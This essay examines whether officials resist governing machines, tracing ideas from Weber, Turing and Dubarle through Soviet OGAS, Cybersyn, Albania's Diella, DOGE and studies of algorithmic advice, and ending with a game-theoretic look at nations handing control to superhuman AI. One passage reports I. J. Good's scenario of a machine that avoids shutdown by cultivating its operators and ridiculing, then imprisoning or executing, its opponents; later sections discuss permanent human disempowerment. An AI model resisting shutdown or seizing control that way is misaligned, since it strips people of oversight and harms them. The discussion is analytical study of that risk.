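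Suppose instead that the taxpayers have the machine and the office does not. If 1% of them used to appeal, and the machine finds good grounds for 10% to do so, the office has 100,000 appeals to hear instead of 10,000. It might have to simplify its rules or concede many of the appeals. If both sides have machines, the outcome depends largely on which machine is better and who decides the appeals.

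Officials would have little to bargain with if a government decided to replace them. In Weber's account, they own neither their posts nor their files and equipment, so nobody has to buy them out. Their security comes from being hard to replace. He observed that officials normally go on working after a revolution or an enemy occupation. Conquerors keep officials on because they cannot run the country themselves, but a superhuman machine might be able to run it.

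Officials could respond by keeping the files from the machine. C. Maxwell Cade, in the 1966 passage that lukeprog quotes, saw an "awful dilemma" for political leaders. Limiting the machine's data would make its political and economic decisions worse, but not limiting it would in effect surrender control of the nation to the machine's judgment. So an official who withheld files would have a respectable reason as well as a selfish one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had motivated the official.

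### Experts who hide what they do

In 1947, Turing predicted that a computer's "masters" might defend themselves in a similar way, by surrounding their work with mystery. He was lecturing to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, which he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. He expected it to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", which then meant people who calculated by hand. He divided the staff it would need into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards and repair it.

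Turing thought the machine would eventually take over from both its servants and its masters. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced because, once any technique became routine, someone could write instructions that let the machine carry it out alone. He expected masters who refused to write these instructions to make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion, and he called this reaction "a very real danger".

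Turing's masters governed nobody, but they would have protected themselves as Weber's officials did, by keeping their knowledge secret. Turing's reason for thinking the masters replaceable applies even more strongly to officials. Weber held that office work follows general rules that people can learn. The more completely an office reduces its work to rules, the easier it is to write a program that does the work. An official who uses discretion, or who knows which rules everyone ignores, is harder to replace.

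Louis Couffignal, who designed France's first calculating machines, openly connected machine design with the organisation of office work. According to *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010), a history of the idea of a governing machine, he said that his machine would replace a calculating office, and that arranging its parts was above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. He modelled its logical structure on that of a business.

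Experts can use mystery to protect themselves only while nobody can see through it. A minister cannot easily tell whether an expert's explanation is gibberish, but could ask a superhuman adviser. Experts who wanted to keep this protection would have to act early, by preventing people from building such an adviser or consulting it.

I. J. Good thought that a machine could buy its staff's cooperation. In a 1970 passage, which lukeprog also quotes, he answered people who proposed to control a superhuman machine by being ready to switch it off. The machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned or executed. Until that last stage the machine uses no force, and each official who accepts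 its advice may be acting reasonably.

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén imagined a complete transfer of power to computers in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, published in Swedish in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. Its narrator, writing in the far future, treats human beings mainly as the creatures who made computers possible. The narrator regards it as obvious progress that people left government to computers after discovering that organising society was too complicated for the human brain, or even for many brains working together.

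Much of the book's satire is aimed at politicians and administrators. If they claim the right to rule because they understand a complicated society, they have no answer when a machine understands it better. Their claim assumes that knowledge confers authority, which philosophers dispute. Later in the book, the computers break down and the civilisation that depends on them collapses. A government might therefore keep some officials who can still run things without computers, as a backup. These officials would need regular practice, and people would have to put up with slower decisions during it.

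### The governing machine

Turing worried about experts who would obstruct the machine, while the friar Dominique Dubarle worried about a state that would make full use of it. Dubarle, a theologian with a strong interest in logic, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Triclot counts the review among the first articles on the new machines in the general press. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to digital technology, reprinted it in its 2021 pamphlet *Règne machinal*.

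Dubarle began with the large American calculating machines, then discussed others, such as reading devices for the blind and predictors for anti-aircraft guns. He thought a machine could also run a postal cheque centre and perhaps manage a bank. He then imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, take account of average human psychology, and predict what was likely to happen. Finally, he described a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would cover all of a state's political decisions.

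Dubarle used the mathematical theory of games to explain how such a machine would control people. In this theory, which John von Neumann had developed, each player's best move depends on what the others may do. Dubarle treated economic and political life as a set of such games. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in each game and the only one coordinating them all. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the state's plan. The state could force this choice just by playing well, without any outside violence.

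This regimentation differs from the kind that comes with a job, so the end of work would not free people from it. A citizen in Dubarle's state might have no fixed hours or supervisor but would still do what the plan required, because every alternative was worse.

Dubarle did not think such a machine was imminent, because people change the rules of their games as they play, partly in reaction to the results, and this makes predictions unstable. He pointed to the American presidential election of the previous month, which Harry Truman had won after the Gallup poll predicted his defeat. He thought predictions could become stable only if most people were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or were willing to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice.

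Dubarle's argument assumes that only the state has the machine. If companies, unions and private citizens had machines of similar quality, the state would not win every game, and it would have to allow for opponents who were predicting its moves. The assumption was reasonable in 1948, when hardly any computers existed and each filled a large room. It is less safe if people can consult such machines at home, unless the state's machine is much better than theirs.

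Dubarle was a friar, but he asked only that the builders of cybernetics add some anthropologists, and perhaps a philosopher, to their teams. He did not complain that the machine would take God's place. According to Triclot, French engineers and planners kept the idea of the governing machine but dropped the warning, and came to think of the computer as a tool for managing organisations rationally. Dubarle himself helped with this work in the early 1960s, when he sat on the terminology committee of the French society for operational research, the application of mathematics to such management.

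### Wiener's answer

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener quoted Dubarle's warning at length and agreed with much of it. But he did not think the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to have a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose and could not allow for the enormous range of things people might do. He feared instead that a person or a group might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might control their populations without any machine, through techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had conceived them.

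Wiener thought the second danger had already arrived. Both sides in the Cold War were using game theory to plan policy, and he saw this as a sort of governing machine made up of people who thought mechanically. He described government bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood that use human beings as cogs and levers. He thought neither these nor metal machines would give the right answers unless people asked the right questions. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

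His first reason for calm, that the machines are crude, does not apply to superhuman ones. His warning about the people who use machines still applies, and becomes more serious as the machines improve. The warning also makes the bureaucratic objection look odd. If a bureau is already a machine, officials who object to a computer are defending one machine against another, and the public might reasonably ask which is easier to correct. A person can at least appeal to an official's sympathy, though Weber thought a good official should decide without affection or enthusiasm.

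Some people trained as officials shared Dubarle's fear. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the ENA, the school that trained France's senior civil servants, wrote about computerised files in *Le Monde* in October 1980. By his figures, France had 120,000 of them, and the average French person appeared in 200. In the article, which Pièces et main d’œuvre also reprint, he argued that the administration's slowness had often let people escape its rules, and that computers were making this harder.

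Kalfon asked whether the gaps in official control had been real freedoms or only conveniences. Some let people cheat, but a rule that officials enforce only occasionally is milder in practice than one they always enforce, and legislators may have set the penalty with occasional enforcement in mind. He also worried about information that computers deduce. He wrote that a computer could already use a passport photograph to produce a picture of the same person 25 years older. An office might therefore confront people with facts about themselves that they had never supplied or even suspected. He proposed a right to have information forgotten, and thought that people who avoided responsibility by assigning it to a machine were giving up their freedom.

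### Punch cards and people in the mass

American students took up the same fear in the 1960s. *Humanist Critique*, an online collection on computers in popular culture, quotes the historian Fred Turner on the Free Speech Movement, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 1964. Turner writes that the movement's marchers saw computers as symbols of dehumanisation, centralised bureaucracy and, eventually, the Vietnam War. The university registered students on punch cards, which usually carried a warning not to fold, spindle or mutilate them, and protesters asked to be treated with the same care.

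The students' main grievance was a ban on political activity on campus, which administrators could have enforced without computers. So although the protests are good evidence of what computers meant to these students, they reveal little about how computers affected them. Turner adds that by the 1990s, computers had come to represent individual freedom and community. The change is probably partly because many people had a computer at home by then.

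The social scientist Donald Michael described the danger more fully in *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962). "Cybernation" was his word for automation combined with computers. He expected it to take over clerical and middle-management jobs as well as factory work. He also expected a small, almost separate society of people who understood the advanced computers, while most citizens could no longer follow how their government reached its decisions. He argued that planners who relied on computers would tend to think about people in the mass, because computers deal best with statistics about large groups.

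In Michael's forecast, many administrators lose their jobs and the public still has less control. He thought this could happen without superhuman machines if machines handled some kinds of information much better than others and few people could check the results.

### Decisions nobody wants to own

A government could also regiment people without intending to, if its officials stopped making decisions themselves. Burck took much of his material on this abdication from an article in *Science* by the engineer David L. Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. They warned that people were treating special problems as routine calculations. For example, an office might plan a highway by computing physical factors and overlook how ugly the road would make its surroundings. They thought the computer's neat, consistent answers appealed to people who wanted to escape responsibility.

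Officials have a particular reason to welcome a computer's answers. Weber wrote that officials keep to formal rules because departing from them allows arbitrary treatment. An official who refuses a permit because a rule or a computer's answer requires it is safe from the charge of favouritism. This counts against the bureaucratic objection, at least for machines that leave officials in their jobs, because cautious officials might be the first to want them.

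Burck thought Johnson and Kobler had made a one-sided case based on supposition rather than experience. He argued that most computers belonged to businesses, and that a company that let a machine make its important decisions would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This point is fair for companies but weak for governments, because citizens who dislike a tax office's decisions cannot choose another office. Voters can remove a government, but they seldom do so over how an office handles its files.

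Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, made a broader criticism in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He agreed with the many people who believed that the computer had arrived just in time to save American institutions from being overwhelmed by paperwork, but he regretted that it had. Without computers, he argued, the pressure of growth might have forced governments and companies to reform themselves, for instance by giving more decisions to local offices. Computers let them keep growing without such reforms.

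If Weizenbaum was right, the first thirty years of computing entrenched the officials' order, which is the opposite of what the bureaucratic objection predicts. It is hard to know whether the reforms would have happened without computers. Officials had handled earlier large increases in paperwork by hiring more clerks, and they might have done so again.

One of his examples is the secret American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970. Military staff arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the raids into false ones, which went to members of the government who did not know the secret. Officials gained a new way to keep secrets, and they could blame the computers for it. An admiral later complained that officials had become slaves to the computers, although the computers had only followed instructions.

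Weizenbaum concluded that people should not let computers make certain decisions, however well computers could make them. Unlike Burck's dismissal of the fear of abdication, this conclusion does not depend on how well a machine judges, so it would still hold for a superhuman machine. But Weizenbaum had to rely on his readers to agree about which decisions were too human to leave to a computer.

### When each fear would come true

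The officials' fear would come true if people no longer depended on an office for anything it could withhold, including information. Plentiful goods would not be enough, because machines cannot make more land in the middle of Paris and someone would still have to decide who lives there. People would also still commit crimes and have disputes with their neighbours. An unregimented society would therefore probably keep courts and land registries, even if it stopped recording people's working hours.

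The opposite fear, of a regimented society, would come true if a few people controlled the machines and everyone else depended on them for a living, with no rival machine to consult and no effective way to appeal. The table gives four possible arrangements in a society where machines do nearly all the work.

| Arrangement | Officials' hold on the public | Regimentation of the public |
|---|---|---|
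| People own machines that feed and house them | Weakens | Weakens |
| The state pays everyone an income without conditions | Weakens, though the state could add conditions later | Weakens |
| Officials use machines to decide who deserves an income | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| A machine applies the rules without officials | Disappears | Continues, and may strengthen |

In the last arrangement, officials lose their positions and the public is no freer. The officials' fear for themselves and Dubarle's fear for everyone else would come true, but the officials' fear of disorder would not. The bureaucratic objection usually combines the officials' two fears, but an official who cared only about order might welcome this machine, while one who cared only about keeping the job would oppose it however orderly the result.

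Both fears could also come true for the same person in different parts of life. Someone living on a basic income might get up at noon and answer to no employer, while a machine recorded every purchase and journey. The rules might also affect some people more than others. Weber thought only capitalist entrepreneurs had kept some immunity from control by officials, because they knew their own business better than officials did. The owners of superhuman machines might have the same immunity, because their machines could give them an even greater advantage in knowledge.

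One feared outcome could also lead to the other. Officials might adopt machines to enforce their rules more fully, and write down in detail how they make decisions so that the machines could make them. By Turing's reasoning about routine techniques, this would make the officials replaceable. A government that wanted to save money could then dismiss them and have the machines continue to enforce the rules.

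## How officials responded to computers in government

According to the bureaucratic objection, officials will resist a machine that could take over their work because they fear they could no longer keep the public in order. But officials may also resist because they expect to lose rank or think the machine will do the work badly. No twentieth-century government had a superhuman machine, but reformers in several countries wanted to give officials' work to computers. The Soviet Union is the best early test because its officials planned almost the whole economy.

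### The Soviet campaign against cybernetics

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put a computer in military uniform on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the Soviet reaction in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, mocked capitalists for dreaming of obedient robots that would replace class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight. He had apparently learned what he knew of cybernetics from *Time*. Other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities and joined in, and Soviet libraries withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

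Some Soviet atheists said that cybernetics was on a "straight road toward open idealism and religion". They worried that talk of thinking machines would encourage religious faith, which some Christians feared it would erode.

The critics were mostly journalists and philosophers, and they did not defend the work of administrators. They said factory owners and generals would use machines to control everyone else, which is closer to Dubarle's fear of the governing machine than to the bureaucratic objection. Peters argues in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012) that the campaign against cybernetics was directed at America more than at computers. He finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and notes that some of the critics attacked cybernetics with indifference and even fatigue.

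The Soviet armed forces, meanwhile, were secretly building computers as fast as they could. Two state bodies began competing in 1950 to produce a large machine for military calculations, and the winning design helped with work on the hydrogen bomb. The engineers had to avoid words that might suggest machines could think, so they said "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". According to Gerovitch's *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, some scientists protected themselves by translating their theories into political language, and others by insisting that the content of science had nothing to do with ideology.

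The reversal began with Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer who found Wiener's book in a secret military library in 1952 and decided it was serious science. He wrote a defence of it with two mathematicians, including Sergei Sobolev, who had helped build the atomic bomb. The editors of the journal *Problems of Philosophy* agreed to publish the article if the Communist Party gave permission. According to Peters, Party officials accepted that the line on cybernetics had to change, but said it could not change immediately and asked for public lectures first. Kitov and his colleague Aleksei Lyapunov lectured for two years, and the article appeared in 1955.

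The first administrators known to have considered using computers in government helped advance cybernetics. Peters thinks it appealed to Soviet officials because it seemed to offer complete control of information without Stalin's violence. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme gave cybernetics a crucial part in building communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

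Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation visited the Soviet Union in 1959, while attitudes were changing, and later reported on them, citing a Soviet author who found sceptics "among administrative personnel". This is one of the few early statements that attribute resistance to government officials, but it is second-hand and describes doubt about machines rather than fear of them. In 1962 Admiral Aksel Berg, who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, complained more harshly of "some conservatives who do not wish to comprehend elementary truths", according to Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Berg wanted the machines, and he was as dismissive of his opponents as Turing and Clarke had been of theirs.

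American officials did express fear of Soviet computers. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". An air force commander later feared that Moscow might impose a centralised, computer-run system on the United States. Both men were afraid of too much order and of a rival's machines. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts, who concluded that the danger was imaginary. When Wiesner toured the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

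### Glushkov's network

Soviet planners had too much to keep track of. According to New East Digital Archive, a website on the culture of the former Eastern bloc, 3 million officials were following the economy's flows of information in 1960. Forecasters at the time expected that within 20 years the job would need as many officials as the country had workers.

In 1959 Kitov proposed a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and plan the economy in peacetime, when the forces would not need the centres' full capacity. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military did not want civilian work on its machines. Kitov had also criticised the Defence Ministry's use of computers, and he lost his post and his Party membership.

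Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in the early 1960s. He called his version the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. Computers at factories and offices across the country would send data to regional centres, which would pass it to a main centre in Moscow. The government would still plan production instead of leaving it to market prices, but computer models would predict shortages and surpluses. According to Peters's essay *The Soviet InterNyet*, published by CIRSD, Glushkov also hoped for electronic money. OGAS might have held more information about the Soviet economy than any ministry did, though it would not have reasoned better than people in general.

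In 1965 the Soviet leadership passed over Glushkov's plan for cheaper reforms associated with the economist Yevsei Liberman, who said they would cost only the paper they were printed on, as e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* recounts. News of ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, then revived interest in Glushkov's plan. On 1 October 1970 he presented it to the Politburo, the Party's highest committee.

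The Soviet finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the proposed national computer network outright, saying that nobody needed it and that computers could already switch the lights on and off in hen houses. Baraniuk (2016), in *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start*, reports a rumour that Garbuzov's real concern was the balance of power between his ministry and the Central Statistical Administration. The leadership rejected the network and supported only the expansion of separate local systems.

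TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* says that the statistical agency itself and the State Planning Committee opposed the plan, and that both feared losing influence. These accounts are compatible if they describe different versions of the plan, since an agency could resist a network run by someone else and support one it would run itself.

There were also legitimate reasons to reject OGAS, and a finance minister concerned only with public money might have voted as Garbuzov did. Some estimates put the system's cost at 20 billion roubles and its staff at 300,000. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) quotes a January 1970 census that found about 5,500 computers in the whole Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. The Moscow institute meant to design the national system got its first computer in 1967. The machine was slow and unreliable, and the institute had to install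 it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own.

Much of the story of the meeting also comes from Glushkov, who had strong reason to blame his opponents. He dictated his recollections to his daughter in January 1982, during the last days of his life. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* also describes resistance among his own deputies, which he was better placed to know about. He urged them to pass small decisions down to their subordinates, but they would not give up the allocation of flats, which he called "a question of the real power in the institute". They had also argued for six months about who should have which rooms. Glushkov replaced the argument with a procedure in which one technical worker would keep a record of the rooms and the chief engineer would set a standard amount of space for each piece of equipment. This would also stop people from cheating by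 double counting.

OGAS might have done the same to the ministries on a much larger scale. An official who decides who gets steel or a flat has favours to give. If those decisions came from a calculation that anyone could check, he would have none, and he could lose a great deal of influence while keeping his job and salary.

### Where Gerovitch and Peters differ

Gerovitch argues in Baltic Worlds that computerised planning threatened the established hierarchy, and that officials at every level resisted it. They rarely had to reject proposals outright, because they reviewed, revised and reorganised them until nothing was left of the reform and a national network had no clear purpose. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the proposals through these rounds of debate. He also finds a flaw in the reformers' strategy, which is that they hoped to reform the government with "a technological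 tool whose uses the government itself defined" (quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, 2020).

Peters acknowledges his debt to Gerovitch's research but doubts that the Soviet state worked as a hierarchy at all. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, conducted by Hutchings, he calls it a "heterarchy", in which informal ties and rival institutions mattered more than official ranks. In the introduction to his 2016 book, reprinted in part in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, he blames "unregulated competition" among self-interested institutions and officials for the failure of the Soviet network, which he calls "neither natural nor inevitable". The Americans built their network with state money and cooperation, so in his view the capitalists behaved like socialists, while the socialists competed like capitalists.

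The historian of science Loren Graham, reviewing the book, thought the ministries' resistance was close to inevitable. He argued that people in a socialist economy compete for prestige and influence because they cannot compete for money, so no reform could have made the ministries cooperate willingly.

Evidence supports both historians. The repeated reviews look like officials protecting the hierarchy, while the Defence Ministry's behaviour looks more like rivalry. When economists asked the ministry in the mid-1960s to share the network it was building, it replied that it got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, adding, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The historians also disagree less than they seem to, since Gerovitch himself compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms.

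In both accounts, officials were protecting themselves against other officials, and neither account requires that they feared disorder. OGAS would have tightened central planning without giving factory workers any more freedom.

### Computers the ministries kept for themselves

The Soviet government spent heavily on computerised management in the 1970s, so officials did not simply fear computers. Each ministry set up its own system, which could not exchange information with the others, and Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that officials used these computers to protect their power. Only months before the Politburo rejected OGAS, the Central Committee decided to create its own computing centre, as Pivovarov shows from Party archives in *Из истории создания информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС (1969-1970 гг.)* (2023).

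This is strong evidence for a rival to the bureaucratic objection. On the rival view, officials like computers that extend their own control and resist only those that extend someone else's. That explains why the same ministries bought computers but blocked the network, and why the armed forces, which controlled their own machines, never had to be persuaded.

Tighter control through paperwork did not make Soviet officials better informed. In the early 1970s, about 4 billion documents a year passed through the Soviet economy. By the mid-1980s there were about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen, and a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron. Lower-level officials also altered figures to look better before sending them up, so the computers were often processing false data. A more capable machine might have detected some of the false figures, which would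 have given these officials another reason to dislike it.

### Project Cybersyn

In 1971 Chile's socialist government invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a low-budget system for running the industries it was nationalising. Project Cybersyn connected factories by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked their output for unusual changes. Beer wanted to protect the factories' independence, so he designed the system to warn a factory first and tell its superiors only if the problem lasted beyond an agreed time. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the remaining trucks.

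The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn before anyone could learn how Chilean officials would have treated a finished version. Buckermann argues in *On Socialist Cybernetics* that Cybersyn and OGAS were both meant partly to replace government by persons, but that the states involved grew stronger instead of withering away. The Soviet record supports him. The Chilean state, however, grew stronger under the generals who had overthrown Cybersyn's sponsors, so its growth is hard to attribute to cybernetics.

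### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that his new government would include an AI "minister" called Diella. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had developed Diella with Microsoft's help, and since January Diella had been answering questions on the government's website for public services. Rama wanted it to gradually take over decisions on public tenders, so that there would be no official to bribe or threaten.

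Rama defended Diella's appointment on grounds of honesty more than knowledge, arguing that a machine has no relatives to favor and no bank account for bribes. This argument makes it awkward for officials to object, because a procurement officer who publicly defends his right to award contracts invites suspicion that he profits from it. The loudest objections came from opposition politicians, who had no government posts of their own to defend. They called the appointment unconstitutional and disrupted the session of parliament at which Diella appeared on a screen to give a speech.

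The virtual minister's legal position was less novel than its title, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up. Authority therefore stayed with a human, and arguably a more powerful one than before. In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning assistants for the 83 members of parliament from his party.

In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for AKSHI's director and her deputy, whom they suspected of rigging tenders. The prosecutors had not proved this, but the case shows how corruption could continue even if a machine awarded the contracts. Somebody has to buy the machine, choose its data and write its instructions, and bribing that person could be worth more than bribing any procurement officer. Early in 2026 the actress whose face is used for Diella took the government to court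 over her image.

### The United States in 2025

The American government went further than Albania in using AI on officials' work, though it gave no AI system an official title. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led in its first months. In February the government's personnel office emailed more than two million federal workers asking what they had done in the past week. NBC News reported that a language model would analyze the answers to help decide whose jobs were necessary.

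Several agencies, including the FBI, told their staff not to reply. Trump had appointed the heads of these agencies, and they did not generally oppose his plans. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said the bureau would review its employees through its own procedures. Like Soviet ministers, the agency heads seem to have wanted to keep control of their own organizations.

Other officials objected to the technology's purpose. On 25 February, 21 technical staff whose office had become part of DOGE resigned together. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. They built software for a living, so they probably did not resign out of fear of computers.

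The machines' poor quality gave officials another reason to object. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the code that a DOGE engineer had written to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A language model processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". It also put the value of roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply act on its output. The department replied that its staff had reviewed the results before cancelling anything.

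A second tool fit the bureaucratic objection more closely because it targeted the rules themselves. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a DOGE program that scanned federal regulations and marked those that no law required. DOGE hoped to use it to abolish half of about 200,000 rules. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the program sometimes wrongly flagged officials as having misread the law.

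In this case a machine was helping to loosen regimentation, at least for the businesses and landlords bound by the rules. But elected and appointed leaders had chosen to use it that way, and they could have used the same program to find and fill gaps in the rules. About 300,000 people left the federal civil service during 2025, most by accepting offers to resign or retire. AI did not take over most of their work, and career officials lost power that year mainly to other people in government.

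### Machines that officials wanted

Officials raise few objections when a machine saves them trouble and leaves them in charge. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months. It drafted emails and summarised meetings, and took no decisions away from anyone. The civil servants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to give it up. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade also found that staff liked the assistant, but found no good evidence that they had become more productive. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, but it is evidence against the idea that officials dislike clever machines as such.

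From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the applicants with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials were not told why a case had scored highly. Over many years, in a wider campaign against fraud, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded that many repay large sums, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

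No official lost rank because of this program, and for years few officials resisted it. It is the clearest case here of a computer extending officials' control over the public, and it did not require anything close to superhuman ability.

### Whether officials follow algorithmic advice

A scandal shows that some officials followed a bad program, but not whether officials generally defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants chose which of several teachers should lose their job. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and were randomly told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants.

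People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants were readier to act on a low score when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but if so, the result may not hold for officials in a country without such a scandal.

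Also in 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers were similarly selective. They showed 124 officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a system that directs patrols. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their own judgement, and explaining the advice made no difference. The system therefore had very little authority over what they believed or did.

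These experiments used imaginary decisions. Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer, Alipio Ferreira and Bassirou Sarr ran a much larger test on real ones in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025). Senegal's tax inspectors normally choose which firms to audit. For one annual programme, they chose half of the firms, and an algorithm that scored each firm's risk chose the other half. The inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones they had chosen themselves. At first glance, this is what the bureaucratic objection predicts, with officials quietly ignoring a machine that had taken away their discretion.

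But the audits the algorithm selected uncovered 89% less tax evasion than those the inspectors selected, and they did not reduce corruption. The inspectors seem to have known things about local firms that were not in the data. They might also have put less effort into cases they had not chosen, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was. The researchers calculated that even a more advanced machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion, so the inspectors' scepticism was probably justified.

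Evidence on higher-ranking officials comes from American courts. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's assessment of some arrested people but not others. Across 1,891 cases, seeing the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. The trial involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good, and a simple scoring system far weaker than current AI.

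Other judges have done much worse against an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Letting only those judges override it would therefore produce more accurate decisions than letting all or none do so, but a court would need years of records to identify them.

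Officials who override an algorithm may have goals other than accuracy. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, which gave judges a risk score to help them decide which offenders could safely avoid prison. The algorithm gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treated them leniently anyway. In the study's simulations, judges who followed the algorithm strictly would have sent fewer people to prison overall but treated the young more harshly compared with everyone else. The judges probably knew that young offenders were risky. Many people think that youth makes an offender less to blame, and a judge who thinks so would have no reason to change a sentence because of a more accurate prediction of reoffending.

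## How human authority could shrink, and how people propose to keep it

The Virginia judges could treat young offenders leniently because the law left the sentence to them. People can keep this kind of legal authority but lose the ability to use it. A minister might sign every decree that a machine drafts, without the time or knowledge to change any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but no longer influence the direction of civilisation, even if they formally remain in charge. It rates human influence from 0 to 1, and calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. The rating doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so a world run by one person might score as high as a world of democracies.

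### How much to tell the machine

In the 1966 passage that lukeprog reprints, C. Maxwell Cade described how a government might reach this point without wanting to. He thought building a superhuman machine would take such a large national effort that any nation that did it would use the machine for major policy decisions. Its leaders would then get worse advice if they withheld facts from the machine, but would in effect lose control if they didn't.

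For a nation with no rivals, this dilemma is milder than Cade suggested. A government could give the machine everything it needs to forecast the harvest and lose little by withholding its diplomatic secrets. Leaders who told the machine everything could still reject its advice, but they would find it harder to justify doing so because they could no longer argue that it lacked facts they knew.

Settling for worse advice is risky when rivals have better. Cade thought that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world. He concluded that someone was bound to build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. Other nations would have to hand over control too or submit to those that had, and he expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

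A simple game shows how this pressure works. Suppose two rival nations each choose whether to limit their machine or hand control to it. The following made-up scores show how much each nation values each outcome.

| | B limits its machine | B hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its machine** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A hands over control** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

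A and B each score one point more by handing over control, whatever the other does. Both therefore hand it over and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept control.

Suppose the two nations agree to limit their machines. A nation that cheats gets 4 if its rival does not notice, and 2 if the rival notices and cheats too. If the rival notices with probability *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 for keeping the agreement only when *p* is more than one half. So the agreement could hold without trust if each side could usually tell what the other was doing. The scores also depend on Cade being right about domination. If a nation that kept its human ministers fell only slightly behind, its leaders might accept the loss.

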